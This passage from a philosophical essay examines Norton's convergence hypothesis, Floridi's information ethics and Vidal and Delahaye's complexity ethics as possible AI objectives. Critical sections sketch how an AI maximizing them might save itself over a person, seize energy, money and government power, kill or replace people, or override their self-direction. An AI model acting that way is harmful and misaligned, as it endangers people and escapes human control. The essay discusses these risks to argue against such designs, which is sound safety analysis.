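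### Do the two kinds of policy converge?

Bryan Norton, an American philosopher, thought that these conflicts would shrink if people took a long enough view of human interests. According to his convergence hypothesis, policies that serve the human species over the long run will also serve nature, and vice versa. If so, environmentalists could stop arguing about intrinsic value and focus on choosing policies. Norton's idea of human interests included more than what people want to buy. In a 1984 paper, he defended a "weak anthropocentrism" that also counts the preferences people would have after careful reflection, including preferences about what sort of people to be.

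Leopold's essay contains evidence for and against Norton's hypothesis. He thought that species with no known use might turn out to be essential to the soil, and he mentioned a proposal to repair the dust bowl with prairie flowers. If ignorance of this kind is common, a cautious human-centred policy will protect nearly everything. But his Wisconsin farmers are evidence against the hypothesis, since they dropped the practices that were unprofitable. Norton could answer that they were thinking about their own farms over a few years, whereas his hypothesis concerns humanity over centuries.

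Minteer and Robert Manning tested something close to the hypothesis around 2000 by surveying Vermont residents about the Green Mountain National Forest. The respondents held quite different environmental ethics, and many held several at once, but they largely supported the same kind of management. The survey is helpful evidence about people's opinions but weaker evidence about their interests, because few people in Vermont stood to lose a home or a food supply to the forest.

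Callicott thinks Norton underestimates the public. By his account, Norton originally argued that talk of intrinsic value would not persuade people, but they took it up anyway. A draft of the Earth Charter, an international declaration of environmental principles, affirmed the intrinsic value of all beings. Negotiators dropped the phrase, but the version of March 2000 still says that every form of life has value regardless of its worth to human beings. Callicott also found the idea in a plan for managing the fish of Lake Superior. He compares intrinsic value with human rights, which have great practical force although philosophers disagree about where they come from.

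Norton's hypothesis is hardest to defend for species that nobody would miss. Removing 29,000 goats to save a few dozen plants is difficult to justify by any human interest, even a very long-term one, unless the wish to save the plants for their own sake counts as a human interest. Norton's weak anthropocentrism allows that wish to count. But then human-centered and nature-centered policies converge partly because the human-centered ones already include valuing nature for itself, which makes the hypothesis difficult to test.

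Norton's claim, even if correct, is about humanity in the long run. A policy can benefit humanity over two centuries and still take a village's land next year. Human-centred policies can do this as easily as nature-centred ones, and dam projects have done so many times. Protecting the villagers requires a rule about what may be done to individuals, such as a right to refuse removal or to receive fair compensation. Neither Leopold's maxim nor the convergence hypothesis contains such a rule.

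## Floridi's information ethics: respect for everything that exists

Leopold's moral community left out the things people make. In the late 1990s Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher then working at Oxford, proposed including them too. In his theory, which he calls information ethics, a stone, a painting, a database and a vanished civilization all have at least a little value of their own, and people owe each of them some respect.

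Floridi came to this view through computer ethics, which deals with problems such as hacking, privacy and software piracy. He thought that if information had value only as a tool, computer ethics would remain a branch of professional ethics, like that of accountancy. To give it a foundation of its own, he had to show that a thing can matter morally simply because it is made of information.

### Describing a thing as an information object

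Floridi's *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere* (2002) explains the central idea with a chess pawn. If a pawn goes missing, the players can use a cork instead, because a pawn is defined by a set of data, such as its colour and its position on the board, and by rules of behaviour, rather than by its wood or shape. A pawn moves forward one square at a time, or two on its first move, captures diagonally, and turns into a stronger piece if it reaches the far side.

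Floridi calls a bundle of data and behaviour like this an information object. He borrowed the notion from object-oriented programming, in which the programmer packages data with the operations that can act on it. Anything can be described in the same way, including a person. An imaginary woman called Mary, for example, has a current state, a set of attributes and characteristic ways of responding to what happens to her. Floridi claims that Mary is an information object, but not that she is only that.

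Floridi uses levels of abstraction to explain how she can be several things at once. In *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope*, he imagines overhearing a conversation about an unnamed object. Anne, a collector, says that it has an anti-theft device and has had one owner. Ben, who likes to tinker, says that its engine isn't the original one. Carole, an economist, says that its spare parts are expensive. They could be talking about a car, a motorcycle or a plane. Each speaker attends to certain features of the object and ignores the rest, and a level of abstraction is this choice of features.

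A higher level has fewer features, so it covers more things. Mary is a particular person at a low level, a human being at a higher one, and an animal, a living thing and a physical body at successively higher levels. At the informational level she has something in common with everything else that exists.

No level of abstraction is correct for every purpose. Floridi (2008), replying to his critics in *Information Ethics*, observes that a child can treat his father's shoes as ships, but that Columbus could not have reached America in them. The case for using the informational level in ethics therefore depends on its usefulness there, and its obvious weakness is that it leaves out life, feeling and freedom, which most moral theories treat as important.

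### From life to existence

Life-centred ethics treats life as good in itself and suffering as bad in itself. Floridi says his theory replaces "life" with "existence" and "suffering" with "entropy". Every entity then has a right to persist as what it is and to flourish, although other considerations can override both rights. He calls everything that exists the infosphere, a word some readers have taken to mean the internet. Like the holists who value ecosystems, he gives moral standing to wholes as well as to their members.

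He sums up the duties of a moral agent in four laws, which he numbers from zero:

- **Law 0:** agents ought not to cause entropy in the infosphere.
- **Law 1:** they ought to prevent it.
- **Law 2:** they ought to remove it.
- **Law 3:** they ought to promote the flourishing of entities, and of the infosphere as a whole, by preserving, cultivating and enriching them.

"Entropy" here means the destruction or corruption of entities. Burning the only copy of a book causes entropy, and so does defacing a cliff. This is different from entropy in physics and from Shannon entropy. A source of random letters has the highest possible Shannon entropy, but in Floridi's ethics there is nothing wrong with it unless it damages something. Floridi complained in 2008 that he had been explaining this since 1999, though he admitted that he had chosen a word with many meanings.

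Shannon's entropy also has a formula and a unit. Floridi's has neither, so nobody can calculate from his four laws alone whether damaging ten statues is worse than damaging one coral reef. Vidal and Delahaye later chose a mathematical measure to fill the same role.

The order of the laws gives a little guidance. According to Floridi, breaking a lower-numbered law is worse, so causing damage is worse than failing to repair it. An action is good without qualification only if it causes no entropy. He concedes that most actions people call good fall short of this; for example, building a hospital means digging up a field. He accepts such actions when they leave the infosphere better overall, and compares this to the way utilitarians approve of an act that does more good than harm.

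### The argument from Mary

Immanuel Kant held that only rational and free beings have value in themselves, which he called dignity. Floridi tests this by imagining a person, Mary, who is born brain-dead and will never act freely. Most people would still think it wrong to treat her body as a box of spare parts, and a follower of Kant would need to explain why.

A Kantian could answer that Mary deserves no respect, but few people can accept that. Another answer is that she still belongs "in principle" to the class of free beings. If that means only that her being free involves no contradiction, then chickens belong to the class too. If it means that she has the potential for freedom, it is false, because her condition is irreversible. A Kantian might also say that she would have been free had things gone normally. But that implies only that she would have deserved respect in that case, which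 is no reason to respect her as she is.

Floridi concludes that respect for Mary must rest on something she still has. He distinguishes attributes special to persons, such as freedom, from those they inherit from wider classes, such as being alive. When the special attributes are gone, the inherited ones can still support a weaker claim to respect. He then considers a corpse, which has lost life as well. In the *Iliad*, Apollo condemns Achilles for abusing Hector's body, and Floridi agrees that a corpse deserves some respect. The only thing left to respect is its existence as an information object, so he takes such existence to be the minimum needed for intrinsic value, and everything has it.

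Like Leopold, Floridi also argues from history. Moral concern has widened many times, and he sees no good reason for it to stop until it includes everything. He mentions practices that already seem to honour lifeless things, such as a geologists' code against painting numbers on rock faces.

Much of the 2002 paper answers objections. One is that the theory needs an account of what information objects are. Floridi replies that every ethical theory depends on some account of what things are, and that his own account needs more work. A more serious objection comes from the philosopher Paul Taylor, who argued that only living things have a good of their own, because only they can benefit or come to harm. Floridi thinks this excludes too much, because it would deny intrinsic value to God, if there is one, and to the two giant Buddhas of Bamiyan in Afghanistan, which the Taliban blew up in 2001.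 He proposes replacing benefit and harm with enhancement and damage, which can happen to anything.

Floridi holds that everything that exists has some value, so he locates evil in actions and processes. In his view, an object can at worst be worthless, and only an impossible object, such as a square circle, is worthless. Actions can be worse than worthless because they can damage things. He concludes that an infosphere in which nothing ever changed would contain no evil.

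It is also difficult to know what treating a database well involves. People can apply the golden rule to one another because they are alike, but it is hard to imagine oneself in a database's position. Floridi proposed two principles to address this in an earlier version of the paper, *Does information have a moral worth in itself?* (1999). Agents recognise that they are information entities themselves ("ontic uniformity") and extend the respect this involves to other information entities ("ontic solidarity"). These principles explain why an agent might care about a database, but not how to treat it well.

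The 2002 paper adds a thought experiment about two Earths that are identical, except that someone has destroyed a unique database on one of them. Floridi thinks the Earth that still has the database is slightly better because more exists there. Like Moore's and Ross's comparisons of pairs of worlds, this comparison depends on the reader's intuition. Someone who values databases for the sake of their users will agree with Floridi only if somebody might one day consult the surviving one.

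The last objection is that the theory may be right but irrelevant, because weightier concerns will always override the small value of a stone or a file. Floridi answers that sometimes nothing else is at stake, and then the theory still offers some guidance.

### Himma, Brey and Capurro

Kenneth Himma, a philosopher at Seattle Pacific University, wrote the most detailed criticism of the argument. In *There's something about Mary*, Himma (2004) concludes that Floridi's arguments are insufficient and that the thesis is implausible. He offers several other reasons to treat Mary's body with respect. People may owe it to her family, or believe that her soul survives or that God made her. Himma reports that students who believe death is the end of a person often decide, on reflection, that nobody owes the dead anything directly.

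Himma also argues that Floridi's explanation of why people owe something to corpses fails even if the other explanations do too. A corpse and a rock are information objects to the same degree, so being an information object cannot be why people owe the corpse more. Floridi can point to other relevant features of the corpse, but their relevance comes from other moral theories. Anyone who accepts his explanation also has to respect nuclear weapons and heaps of rubbish. Himma thinks it would be reasonable to give up the belief that people owe something to corpses instead.

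Himma argues that nobody could break the four laws. He takes an information object to be a set of statements describing a thing. Statements are abstract, like numbers, so a bomb that destroys a statue leaves every true description of the statue intact. Merely possible things also have descriptions, so people would owe respect to the son that a childless woman never had.

Floridi has an answer, because by entropy he means the destruction of informational objects, "not of information", and by an informational object he means the thing itself, considered as a structure. The bomb does destroy that structure. But this answer makes it harder to see what the word "information" adds. The statue now matters because it exists, and Himma had already suggested that bare material existence would be a more plausible basis for value than having a description. Floridi seems content with this, since he treats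 "information" and "being" as nearly interchangeable.

The Dutch philosopher Philip Brey is more sympathetic. In *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?* (2008), he agrees that moral concern should extend beyond human beings and that some lifeless things deserve respect. He denies that they must therefore have intrinsic value. People respect a neighbour's bicycle for the neighbour's sake and a flag for what it stands for. He also sees no grounds for assuming that organisms, rocks and works of art all deserve respect for the same reason, or that a reason that applies to some things applies to everything.

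Brey mainly objects that the theory gives everything equal value. If things have value only as information objects, then a human being is worth no more than a vat of toxic waste, and people have a duty to help pieces of lint flourish, although other duties can override it. He proposes keeping the idea of respect but dropping the idea of intrinsic value. Lifeless things would then deserve respect because of their symbolic, practical or emotional value to people, and perhaps to animals.

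Floridi replied that Brey had confused having some value with having the same value. Descartes held that all physical things take up space, but he didn't think they were all the same size. Environmentalists can value all life without valuing a spider as much as a person, and they accept culling. Floridi wrote that in information ethics, too, destroying things may be "not only inevitable but also mandatory". He asks for respect as a starting point, which people may set aside when they have reason to.

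This shows that Floridi doesn't believe people and toxic waste are equally valuable, but it doesn't show how his theory accounts for the difference. The theory has no way to measure value as a ruler measures the space a thing takes up, so differences in value have to come from outside the theory, as Brey said.

Floridi also rejected Brey's demand for strong arguments before people start valuing new things. He pointed out that societies have often denied value to slaves, women and foreigners, and suggested that things should count as valuable until "proven guilty". He added that love doesn't need the kind of justification that hatred does. But slaves could suffer and had plans for their lives, as their owners could easily have noticed, and lint has no comparable qualities for people to overlook. Also, in most decisions that matter, looking after one thing means neglecting another, so respecting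 something by default can harm something else.

Rafael Capurro, a philosopher of information, disagrees with Floridi about what value is. In *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology* (2008), he argues that things acquire value through people's dealings with one another. Diamonds are worth a lot because people want them, while people are beyond price because they do the valuing. He also thinks the four laws can't be followed in practice, because computers produce waste, memory depends on forgetting, and people rightly delete viruses and junk mail. He adds that no one can prevent entropy altogether, since everybody dies.

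Floridi answered that Capurro had confused Floridi's concept of entropy with the scientific one. That is true of parts of the criticism, but deleting a computer virus still destroys an entity. Floridi has to say that the deletion prevents greater damage, which again raises the question of how to compare amounts of damage.

Floridi suggested that people may discover value rather than create it, and asked Capurro whether he would have no value if nobody valued him. In a later response, Capurro insisted that value makes no sense without somebody to do the valuing. Floridi's example is a good argument against the view that a person's worth depends on other people's opinions. But it doesn't show that a stone has value, because a stone doesn't care about anything, whereas a person nobody else values still cares about her own life.

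### A person and a unique database

Suppose an archive is on fire and a rescue robot has time for one trip. It can carry out either an unconscious night watchman or the only copy of a database that records the language of a people who have died out.

At the informational level, the watchman and the database are both information objects with a claim to persist. The infosphere loses something whichever one the robot leaves behind, so the law against causing entropy doesn't determine which to save. The robot can't compare the two losses because Floridi's entropy has no unit. It can't choose by rarity either, because there is only one of each.

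Floridi would save the watchman. He contrasts the slight respect that people owe to a customer profile with "absolute respect for human dignity". But this ranking comes from a lower level of abstraction, at which the watchman is alive, has feelings and makes choices. Kant would have reached the same verdict, as would nearly everyone unfamiliar with information ethics. The watchman's protection comes from an older morality that information ethics leaves in place, as with Callicott's rules for protecting people from the land ethic.

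Floridi's theory also ranks moral agents highest in value, because they can look after the infosphere and resist what damages it. This favours the watchman over the database, but for an odd reason, since it makes his value depend on his ability as a caretaker. Mary has no such ability, and a newborn doesn't have it yet. A machine might have more of it than any human. Floridi requires only that a moral agent interact with its surroundings, change its state without prompting, revise its own rules in the light of experience and be capable of causing good or evil. If the ability to look after the infosphere decided who came first, a robot that was able enough would have a reason to save itself and leave the watchman.

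### Minimal respect and maximal flourishing

How safe an AI with this ethics would be depends on which part of it the designers used.

Designers might give the AI ordinary concern for people and add a slight respect for everything else. Whether the AI passed the three tests would then depend almost entirely on the ordinary concern. The extra respect would make the AI hesitate before levelling a hill or wiping an archive for no reason, which people might welcome. But if the AI adds up small claims, those of a trillion stones could together outweigh a person's. Floridi's absolute respect for human dignity prevents this only if the designers make it a rule that no sum can override, rather than a large number in the calculation.

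An AI with minimal respect and no other values would fail all three tests. It would have no reason to favor people over gravel, and since nearly everything it did would damage something, it would have little reason to choose one action over another.

The designers might instead turn the four laws into an objective function, so that the AI tried to make the infosphere flourish as much as possible. This would be safer for human survival than an objective that counted only complexity, because each person has an individual claim to persist, and killing someone is a loss even if the AI can build something equally complex in their place. But the AI would accept losses for the sake of larger gains, as Floridi does himself. People also cause a great deal of entropy by farming, mining, building and making war, and the law on preventing entropy is a reason to stop them. If the AI gave the three laws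 against entropy strict priority over the law on flourishing, its ideal would be an unchanging infosphere, which would contain no evil but in which people could not live.

It is unclear how well an AI following Floridi's ethics would protect human welfare. Floridi describes entropy as more fundamental than suffering, so pain matters to the extent that it damages people or keeps them from developing in a way that suits their nature. On a generous reading, this covers most of welfare, since few people flourish in misery. But under the same law, the AI should also promote the flourishing of everything else, and the law doesn't specify how much of its effort should go to humans.

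The theory has one advantage for human self-direction. Floridi counts freedom as an essential attribute of a person, so an AI that took away people's freedom would turn them into lesser entities, which is entropy in his sense. But his model of good conduct is a gardener who changes the environment for the better. Floridi calls the theory "fundamentally proactive" and says it has no bias in principle against eugenics or human cloning, provided people understand the consequences. A gardener decides which plants to prune and which to pull up, and none of the four laws requires an AI in that role to ask people's permission before improving them.

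### Floridi on artificial agents

Floridi wrote his laws for human stewards of the infosphere, not for a machine to maximize. In his view, humans cannot assume they share this responsibility unless they discover another form of intelligence in the universe.

Floridi has, however, applied the theory to machines as agents. He holds that an artificial agent can be accountable for what it does without being responsible for it, because responsibility requires intentions and consciousness. He compares such agents to search-and-rescue dogs, which save lives although the search is only a game to them. An agent is accountable in the sense that people can identify it as the source of a harm and then modify it or take it out of service. Its designers remain responsible for how they made it.

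The dangers that worried Floridi in 2008 came from quite simple systems. That September, Google News presented a 2002 article about the risk of bankruptcy at United Airlines as new. Automated trading programs reacted, and the share price fell from $12 to $3 before recovering most of the loss the same day. The US Army had also sent three robots armed with machine guns to Iraq. Floridi wanted people to set clear criteria for such machines and check whether the machines met them, and he thought that some kinds perhaps "should never be built". He wanted humans to control how dangerous machines were designed and used, and he did not suggest that the machines would be safe if they respected the infosphere.

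Floridi's more recent work on AI makes it less likely that he would hand stewardship to a machine. In *AI as Agency without Intelligence* (2025), he argues that AI is a new kind of agency, not a new kind of intelligence, because it can pursue a goal successfully without understanding or mental states. If so, AI is not the other form of intelligence that could share the duty to look after the infosphere, and that duty stays with people.

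## Vidal and Delahaye's ethics of organized complexity

Floridi's laws included no unit of measurement, so nobody could use them to weigh one loss against another. Clément Vidal and Jean-Paul Delahaye proposed a unit in a 2019 Springer chapter. They hold that organized complexity makes things valuable, and they measure it by logical depth, which is roughly the time an object's shortest program takes to produce it. They object that an ethics centred on humans gives no way to judge whether it would be wrong to destroy a newly found planet teeming with life, and they think theirs does.

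In his 2013 talk, Bennett considered an earlier version of the idea, that a deed is good if it builds something that would be hard to replace, and listed problems with it. Vidal and Delahaye turned the idea into a set of rules. They also write that it may be possible and desirable for people to maximize the growth of organized complexity instead of human happiness. An AI designer could use that growth as an objective function with little change.

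### Energy, information and depth

Eric Chaisson measures a system's complexity by the rate at which energy flows through it, divided by its mass, which lets him compare galaxies, living things and societies. Vidal and Delahaye object that this overlooks computation. Since the 1960s, the number of calculations a computer can do with a given amount of energy has doubled about every year and a half, so you can tell little about what it does from its energy use. No energy flows through a finished painting, so Chaisson's measure gives it no complexity. Another measure, called emergy, counts the solar energy that went into making a thing. It gives a high score to an aluminium ingot, which takes a lot of energy to produce but is not complicated.

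Like Bennett, Vidal and Delahaye reject Kolmogorov complexity because random strings score highest on it. Logical depth avoids this problem, and they also like that it gives more value to objects that take more work to produce, since these would be harder to rebuild.

Depth doesn't quite measure how hard something is to rebuild, though. A lost record of a million coin flips is shallow but impossible to recreate, while anyone with a computer can recreate the digits of pi, which are supposedly deep. Much of what makes one person different from another may resemble the coin flips, such as whom they happened to meet, what they happened to see, and which parts of it they remember. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) raises a related doubt, that some highly organized objects may have low depth because their organization lies in the length of their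 shortest program, not in its running time.

*Eigenism* (2026), a proposed ethics for a future that humans share with AI, uses a different measure, effective complexity, to quantify how much of a person lives on in others. Effective complexity counts the information in an object's regularities but not in its random noise. Vidal and Delahaye say that depth suits their purpose "at least in a first approximation", and for the rest of the chapter they assume that it works.

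### Preserve, augment, promote

The first imperative is to preserve the organized complexity that already exists. This covers endangered species, monuments and computer backups. It also covers things with no present use, because they may become useful later, as non-Euclidean geometry did when physicists needed it for relativity.

Vidal and Delahaye allow exceptions. Destroying one of a hundred copies of a book is less serious than destroying the last copy. Losing an old structure may not matter much if something else performs its function, and they observe that nobody misses vacuum-tube computers. They also think good management requires deleting what is easy to reconstruct. Nineteenth-century mathematicians put great effort into tables of prime numbers, but modern computers generate primes so fast that storing large tables has little point.

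These exceptions make sense for data but are alarming when applied to people. If machines could do everything that people do, an AI could regard people as it regards vacuum tubes. If it had scanned them in enough detail to rebuild them, it could treat their bodies like tables of primes. Vidal and Delahaye draw neither conclusion, and they warn that spare copies sometimes turn out to be useful, in which case the right choice is to destroy nothing. But an AI might become certain that the copies are useless, and then this warning would give it no reason to keep them.

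The second imperative is to augment organized complexity. Because of Bennett's slow growth law, people can do this only gradually, by building on earlier work. Delahaye and Vidal's *Organized Complexity* (2016), a companion paper, describes evolution as a long computation with a memory, and language, writing, science and technology as later mechanisms that speed it up.

The third imperative is to recursively promote whatever preserves and augments complexity. Composing a piece of music is level 0, recording it on a CD is level 1, founding a library to keep such recordings is level 2, and helping a government that collects taxes to build libraries is level 3. A library's security system is not very complex, but it has value under this imperative because it protects things that are. A stable climate and a supply of energy have value for the same reason.

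For most people, the third imperative is a reason to support libraries and pay taxes. For a powerful AI, it would also be a reason to acquire energy, money and political influence, since each would help it preserve and create complexity. At level 3, the AI might well decide it would run the government better than the people now in office.

### Five ways to add up complexity

An AI that wanted more complexity would need a way to combine the depths of many things into one score, and Vidal and Delahaye describe five. Suppose population A has two members with depths of 10 and 100, and population B has two members with depths of 50 each. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the depth of a person.

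| Rule | What the AI maximizes | A (10, 100) | B (50, 50) | Better population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Depth of everything taken as one object | About 100 to 110 | About 50 to 100 | A, or at best a tie |
| Additive | Sum of the depths | 110 | 100 | A |
| Egalitarian | Smallest depth | 10 | 50 | B |
| Elitist | Largest depth | 100 | 50 | A |
| Product | Depths multiplied together | 1,000 | 2,500 | B |

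The global score is a range because it depends on how much the two members have in common. If the relations between them add no depth, the pair's depth ranges from about that of its deeper member to the sum of the two members' depths.

If the two members of B are identical, a program can produce one and then copy it, which takes hardly any extra time. The pair therefore has a depth of about 50, but the additive rule counts the same 50 twice and gives 100. An AI following the additive rule could raise its score indefinitely by copying the deepest thing it had. Under the global rule, an AI could delete every duplicate and lose almost none of its score.

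Vidal and Delahaye say that each rule has arguments in its favour, and they don't choose between them. They point out that someone who wants to maximize happiness has to make the same choice. But happiness belongs to creatures that can feel it, while the components in these five rules can be humans, countries, celestial bodies or galaxies. If they are planets, an AI following the egalitarian rule would try to make the least complex planet it could find more complex before it did anything for Earth.

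The results also change when the AI can decide who exists. Suppose it kills the member of A with a depth of 10. The smallest depth rises from 10 to 100, so the killing raises the egalitarian score unless the designers count the dead as zero. The elitist score stays the same. The sum falls from 110 to 100 and the product from 1,000 to 100, but a large enough gain elsewhere would offset either loss.

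### Killing, rare species and equal worth

Vidal and Delahaye want their ethics to explain values that all societies share, such as the condemnation of murder. They argue that each person is a unique product of genes, learning and experience, with a depth that is clearly very high even though nobody knows how to measure it precisely. Killing someone destroys that depth, and injuring someone damages it.

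Vidal and Delahaye defend rare species on different grounds. If only a few members of a species remain, each one carries complexity that nobody could recover once the species was gone. By their reasoning, an animal with millions of others like it deserves less care. But there are about eight billion people, and the same reasoning seems to apply to them, as Callicott said it did in 1980.

Bennett had seen this difficulty. Many copies of a good book are worth scarcely more than one, and he wanted to believe that many people's happiness is different. He suggested that people's experiences differ so much that they scarcely overlap. A listener asked whether the same is true of trees, in which case beavers do a great deal of evil. Bennett replied that individuality fades somewhere below humans and above bacteria.

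How much people's histories overlap depends on where those histories begin. Vidal and Delahaye ask whether a person's history starts at birth, at the parents' birth, or at the origin of life, and leave the question open. If it starts at the origin of life, most of the work of making a person went into things that everybody has, such as cells, eyes and a brain that can learn a language, so one death destroys only the small part that was unique to that person. If it starts at birth, much more of the total is unique to each person, but a newborn then has almost no value.

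*Complexity based moral values*, a 2012 post on the discussion site LessWrong, treats the overlap as a strength. The complexity of a group is roughly the sum of its members' complexities if they have little in common, but not if they are exact duplicates who diverged a few minutes ago. The post suggests that many people's moral intuitions follow the same pattern. This may be right about duplicates, but few would accept that an ordinary woman's life is worth less because she has a great deal in common with her neighbours.

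Vidal and Delahaye admit that their measure, applied strictly, seems to make a genius more valuable than an average person. They reply that people generally assume all human lives have equal value, and that denying this would cause serious social and political trouble. They also think equal rights are most compatible with democracy "and hence global social efficiency". None of these reasons has to do with depth. They justify equality only as a means to an efficient society, so an AI that could run an efficient society without equal rights would have no reason to grant them.

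### The Bitcoin blockchain

Vidal and Delahaye find it remarkable that the digital currency Bitcoin has a deep object, the blockchain, at its core. The blockchain is a public record of payments, divided into blocks. To add a block, computers compete to find a number that, when a fixed formula scrambles it with the block's contents, gives a result below a certain limit. The fastest known method is to try one number after another. Anyone forging the record would have to repeat a vast number of guesses, which makes forgery nearly impossible in practice. Vidal and Delahaye present this as a concrete link between depth and intrinsic value.

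The blockchain is probably deep. A program that prints it can either store the winning numbers or search for them again, and the program that searches is shorter but takes an enormous time to run. It is much less clear that this depth has any value. In *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches* (2018), the computer scientist Hector Zenil objects that the search for these numbers increases the depth of the world without any evident benefit and wastes electricity. Zenil had worked with Delahaye on estimating the depth of images, so he was not hostile to the measure itself.

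A record that nobody can forge has instrumental value, but a currency can have one without all the guessing. Ethereum, another large cryptocurrency, dropped this method in 2022 and cut its electricity use by more than 99 per cent. If depth were intrinsically valuable, something good would have been lost in the change, apart from any effect on security, but it is difficult to say what.

### Would the AI stop at human love?

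Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, criticised proposals of this kind twelve years before the chapter came out. In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), he describes meeting people who believe they have found the one simple goal that would make a superintelligence safe, and his main example of such a goal is complexity. When he asks them about a mother's love for her children, they reply that the AI would see how complicated the relationship is and so encourage it.

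Yudkowsky answers that an AI really searching for complexity would look beyond parental love and "ask if anything else was more complex". The people who stop at parental love already value it and have looked for a reason why the AI would protect it.

He adds that the people he describes have their argument backwards. Someone who valued only complexity would defend a mother's love because it makes the world more complex, and would care less about that love if it became simpler. These people instead recommend complexity because it would lead mothers to love their children, which shows that they care about the love.

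Part of the chapter fits this description, because Vidal and Delahaye recommend organized complexity on the grounds that it recovers many values people already accept, though philosophers commonly test a principle by comparing it with judgments about particular cases. Vidal and Delahaye also sometimes argue in the direction Yudkowsky asks for. They say that pleasure and pain evolved to preserve the complexity of organisms, and that happiness is worth promoting partly because happy people build up their abilities and relationships. They are willing to take happiness out of the foundations of ethics, so they can't simply be defending happiness under another name.

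Their willingness to do this makes it harder to avoid asking what else is more complex. Agreement with familiar judgments is weak evidence about how a maximizer would behave, because a maximizer would look for unfamiliar ways to raise its score. One reply to *Complexity based moral values* draws a comparison with truth. A set of true beliefs is consistent, but forcing beliefs to be consistent doesn't make them true. Similarly, people value many complex things, but the complexity is "a result, not a cause" of what they value.

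An AI might prefer some of Vidal and Delahaye's own examples of depth to families. They count the digits of pi and the blockchain as deep, and a machine could extend both even if no humans were alive. An AI could also fill warehouses with the results of long calculations that have no known shortcut. It could be fairly sure that these results increased depth, whereas nobody knows how to estimate the depth of a family.

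The slow growth law is probably their best reply. If deep things take a long time to make, an AI can't quickly replace people with something better, and it has a reason to keep what it would be slow to rebuild. However, time in this law is measured in steps of computation, not years. The fastest supercomputers perform more than a billion billion operations a second, so an AI might not have to wait long. Zenil concludes that humans "may become irrelevant" to this ethics if something else can produce depth more efficiently.

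The imperative to preserve might still protect people, whatever else the AI built. Vidal and Delahaye weaken it, though, when they discuss whether a murderer deserves respect for his complexity. They say that the three imperatives work together and that preserving can matter less than augmenting or promoting. They favor prison because execution would destroy the murderer's complexity and leaving him free would endanger other people. But if the imperatives can outweigh one another, an AI that expected large enough gains in complexity could kill innocent people.

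Vidal himself has given reasons against making any single quantity the goal. In *Ethics and Complexity*, he and Heylighen criticize moral theories that assume a clear and unchanging measure of benefit. They argue that goals can become irrelevant while people are pursuing them, and that working out every possible course of action would exhaust the computing resources of the universe. These are good reasons not to have an AI maximize depth, and they are hard to reconcile with the suggestion that the growth of complexity could replace happiness as the thing to maximize.

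### A variant that adds meaning

In *Complex-Information Ethics Theory*, published in the *Journal of Big History*, the American physician Ken Solis (2022) proposes a similar theory that doesn't rely on depth. He argues that every measure of complexity is flawed, and instead identifies complex systems by a list of features. They consist of many interacting parts without central control, need a flow of energy, organize themselves, and behave in ways that can't be predicted from the parts alone. People, ecosystems and economies qualify, but novels, paintings and computer chips do not. A great novel would be just paper with ink on it to an alien who knew nothing of human culture.

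Solis gives complex systems intrinsic value, while flags, relics and rare books have instrumental value because they are rare or mean something to people. In one respect this is safer than valuing depth, since a warehouse full of calculations isn't a complex system and would have no intrinsic value. But Solis argues that complex systems have intrinsic value because without them there would be no moral agents, and so no ethics. Oxygen is also necessary for ethics, and that doesn't give it intrinsic value.

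Solis also limits protection to "net positive" systems. Lesser systems that substantially harm greater ones, such as mosquitoes, lose their claim to it. Solis is thinking of harm to humans, but he also writes that the Earth did fine without people and in many ways better. An AI that considered the biosphere, or itself, the greater system could decide that people had lost their claim to protection too.

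### People under an AI that maximized depth

Whether people survived would depend on which rule the AI used to add up complexity. Under the global rule, it might keep only a varied sample of them. Vidal and Delahaye offer Noah's ark as an early example of their ethics, because Noah saves at least one pair of every species so that each can reproduce. The ark preserved every species, but everyone who wasn't on board drowned. Under the additive rule, each person would count separately, but the AI would replace them if it found a deeper use for their matter and energy. Zenil remarks that killing a neighbour may or may not increase depth. If the AI were unsure, it would have no other reason to spare the neighbour.

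Depth is a poor guide to welfare. Vidal and Delahaye count harm as bad when it damages a person's structure or makes the person less effective. This criterion covers injury, illness and severe stress, but not suffering that leaves the structure intact or makes it richer. A life of exile, grief and bad luck may well be deeper than a quiet and contented one, and an AI that valued depth would have no reason to prefer the contented one. Zenil complains that depth also gives little guidance on whether to torture an animal.

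Self-direction has even less support. Vidal and Delahaye say that the choice between a dictatorship and a democracy of about the same complexity depends on how much complexity each would go on to produce. If totalitarian societies were better at preserving and creating it, "then they should be preferred". They believe democracies are better at this because they seem more favourable to diversity, art and science. That may be correct about human governments, but it may not apply to a powerful AI, which, unlike a dictator, could invent theorems and design organisms itself.

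Yudkowsky warns that leaving a single value out of an AI could be disastrous, even if it had all the others. His example is people's wish to control their own lives. He refers to Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in which robots built to serve people and keep them from harm end up forbidding them to do almost anything. An AI that maximized depth wouldn't even aim to keep people safe, and it would let them control their own lives only as long as their choices added more complexity than its own.

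## Benthall's proposal to maximize depth relative to human history

Vidal and Delahaye's ethics would give an AI no reason to prefer the depth of human civilization to the depth of anything else. Sebastian Benthall, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, had tried to supply such a reason five years before their chapter appeared. After hearing the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom talk at Berkeley about superintelligent AI, he posted *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence* (2014) on LessWrong. He changed his formula three times over two posts and their comment threads, while readers kept finding ways for a machine to score well on it without benefiting people.

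### Preserving humanity without defining its values

Benthall asked what anyone would want to program an all-powerful machine to do. He called the machine a "supercontroller" and assumed only that it had an explicit objective function and was arbitrarily good at maximizing it. This let him avoid arguing about what intelligence is. If the machine's objective were to make paperclips, it might kill everyone and wipe out all memory of them. He wanted an objective that would preserve human history and let it continue developing.

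Benthall did not try to list human values. Yudkowsky had warned that leaving out a single value could lead to a fate worse than extinction. In his second post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* (2014), Benthall replied that avoiding extinction and avoiding a dystopia are separate problems, and that an objective that kept humanity in existence would be a good starting point for finding one that also gave people tolerable lives.

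He also argued that his formula contained human values, because it included a description of humanity, which he called h. This would cover people's DNA, the structure of their brains, their culture and technology, and perhaps the entire record of their history. He reasoned that people's values must be somewhere in that data, even if nobody can say where. He admitted that this was a hack, but said the problem was urgent enough for him to accept an imperfect solution.

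### Depth with a head start

Benthall wrote D(x) for the logical depth of a string x. Relative logical depth, D(u/h), is the time a computer takes to produce u when it already has h and needs a program only for the rest. In Benthall's formulas, u describes the whole universe at some future time.

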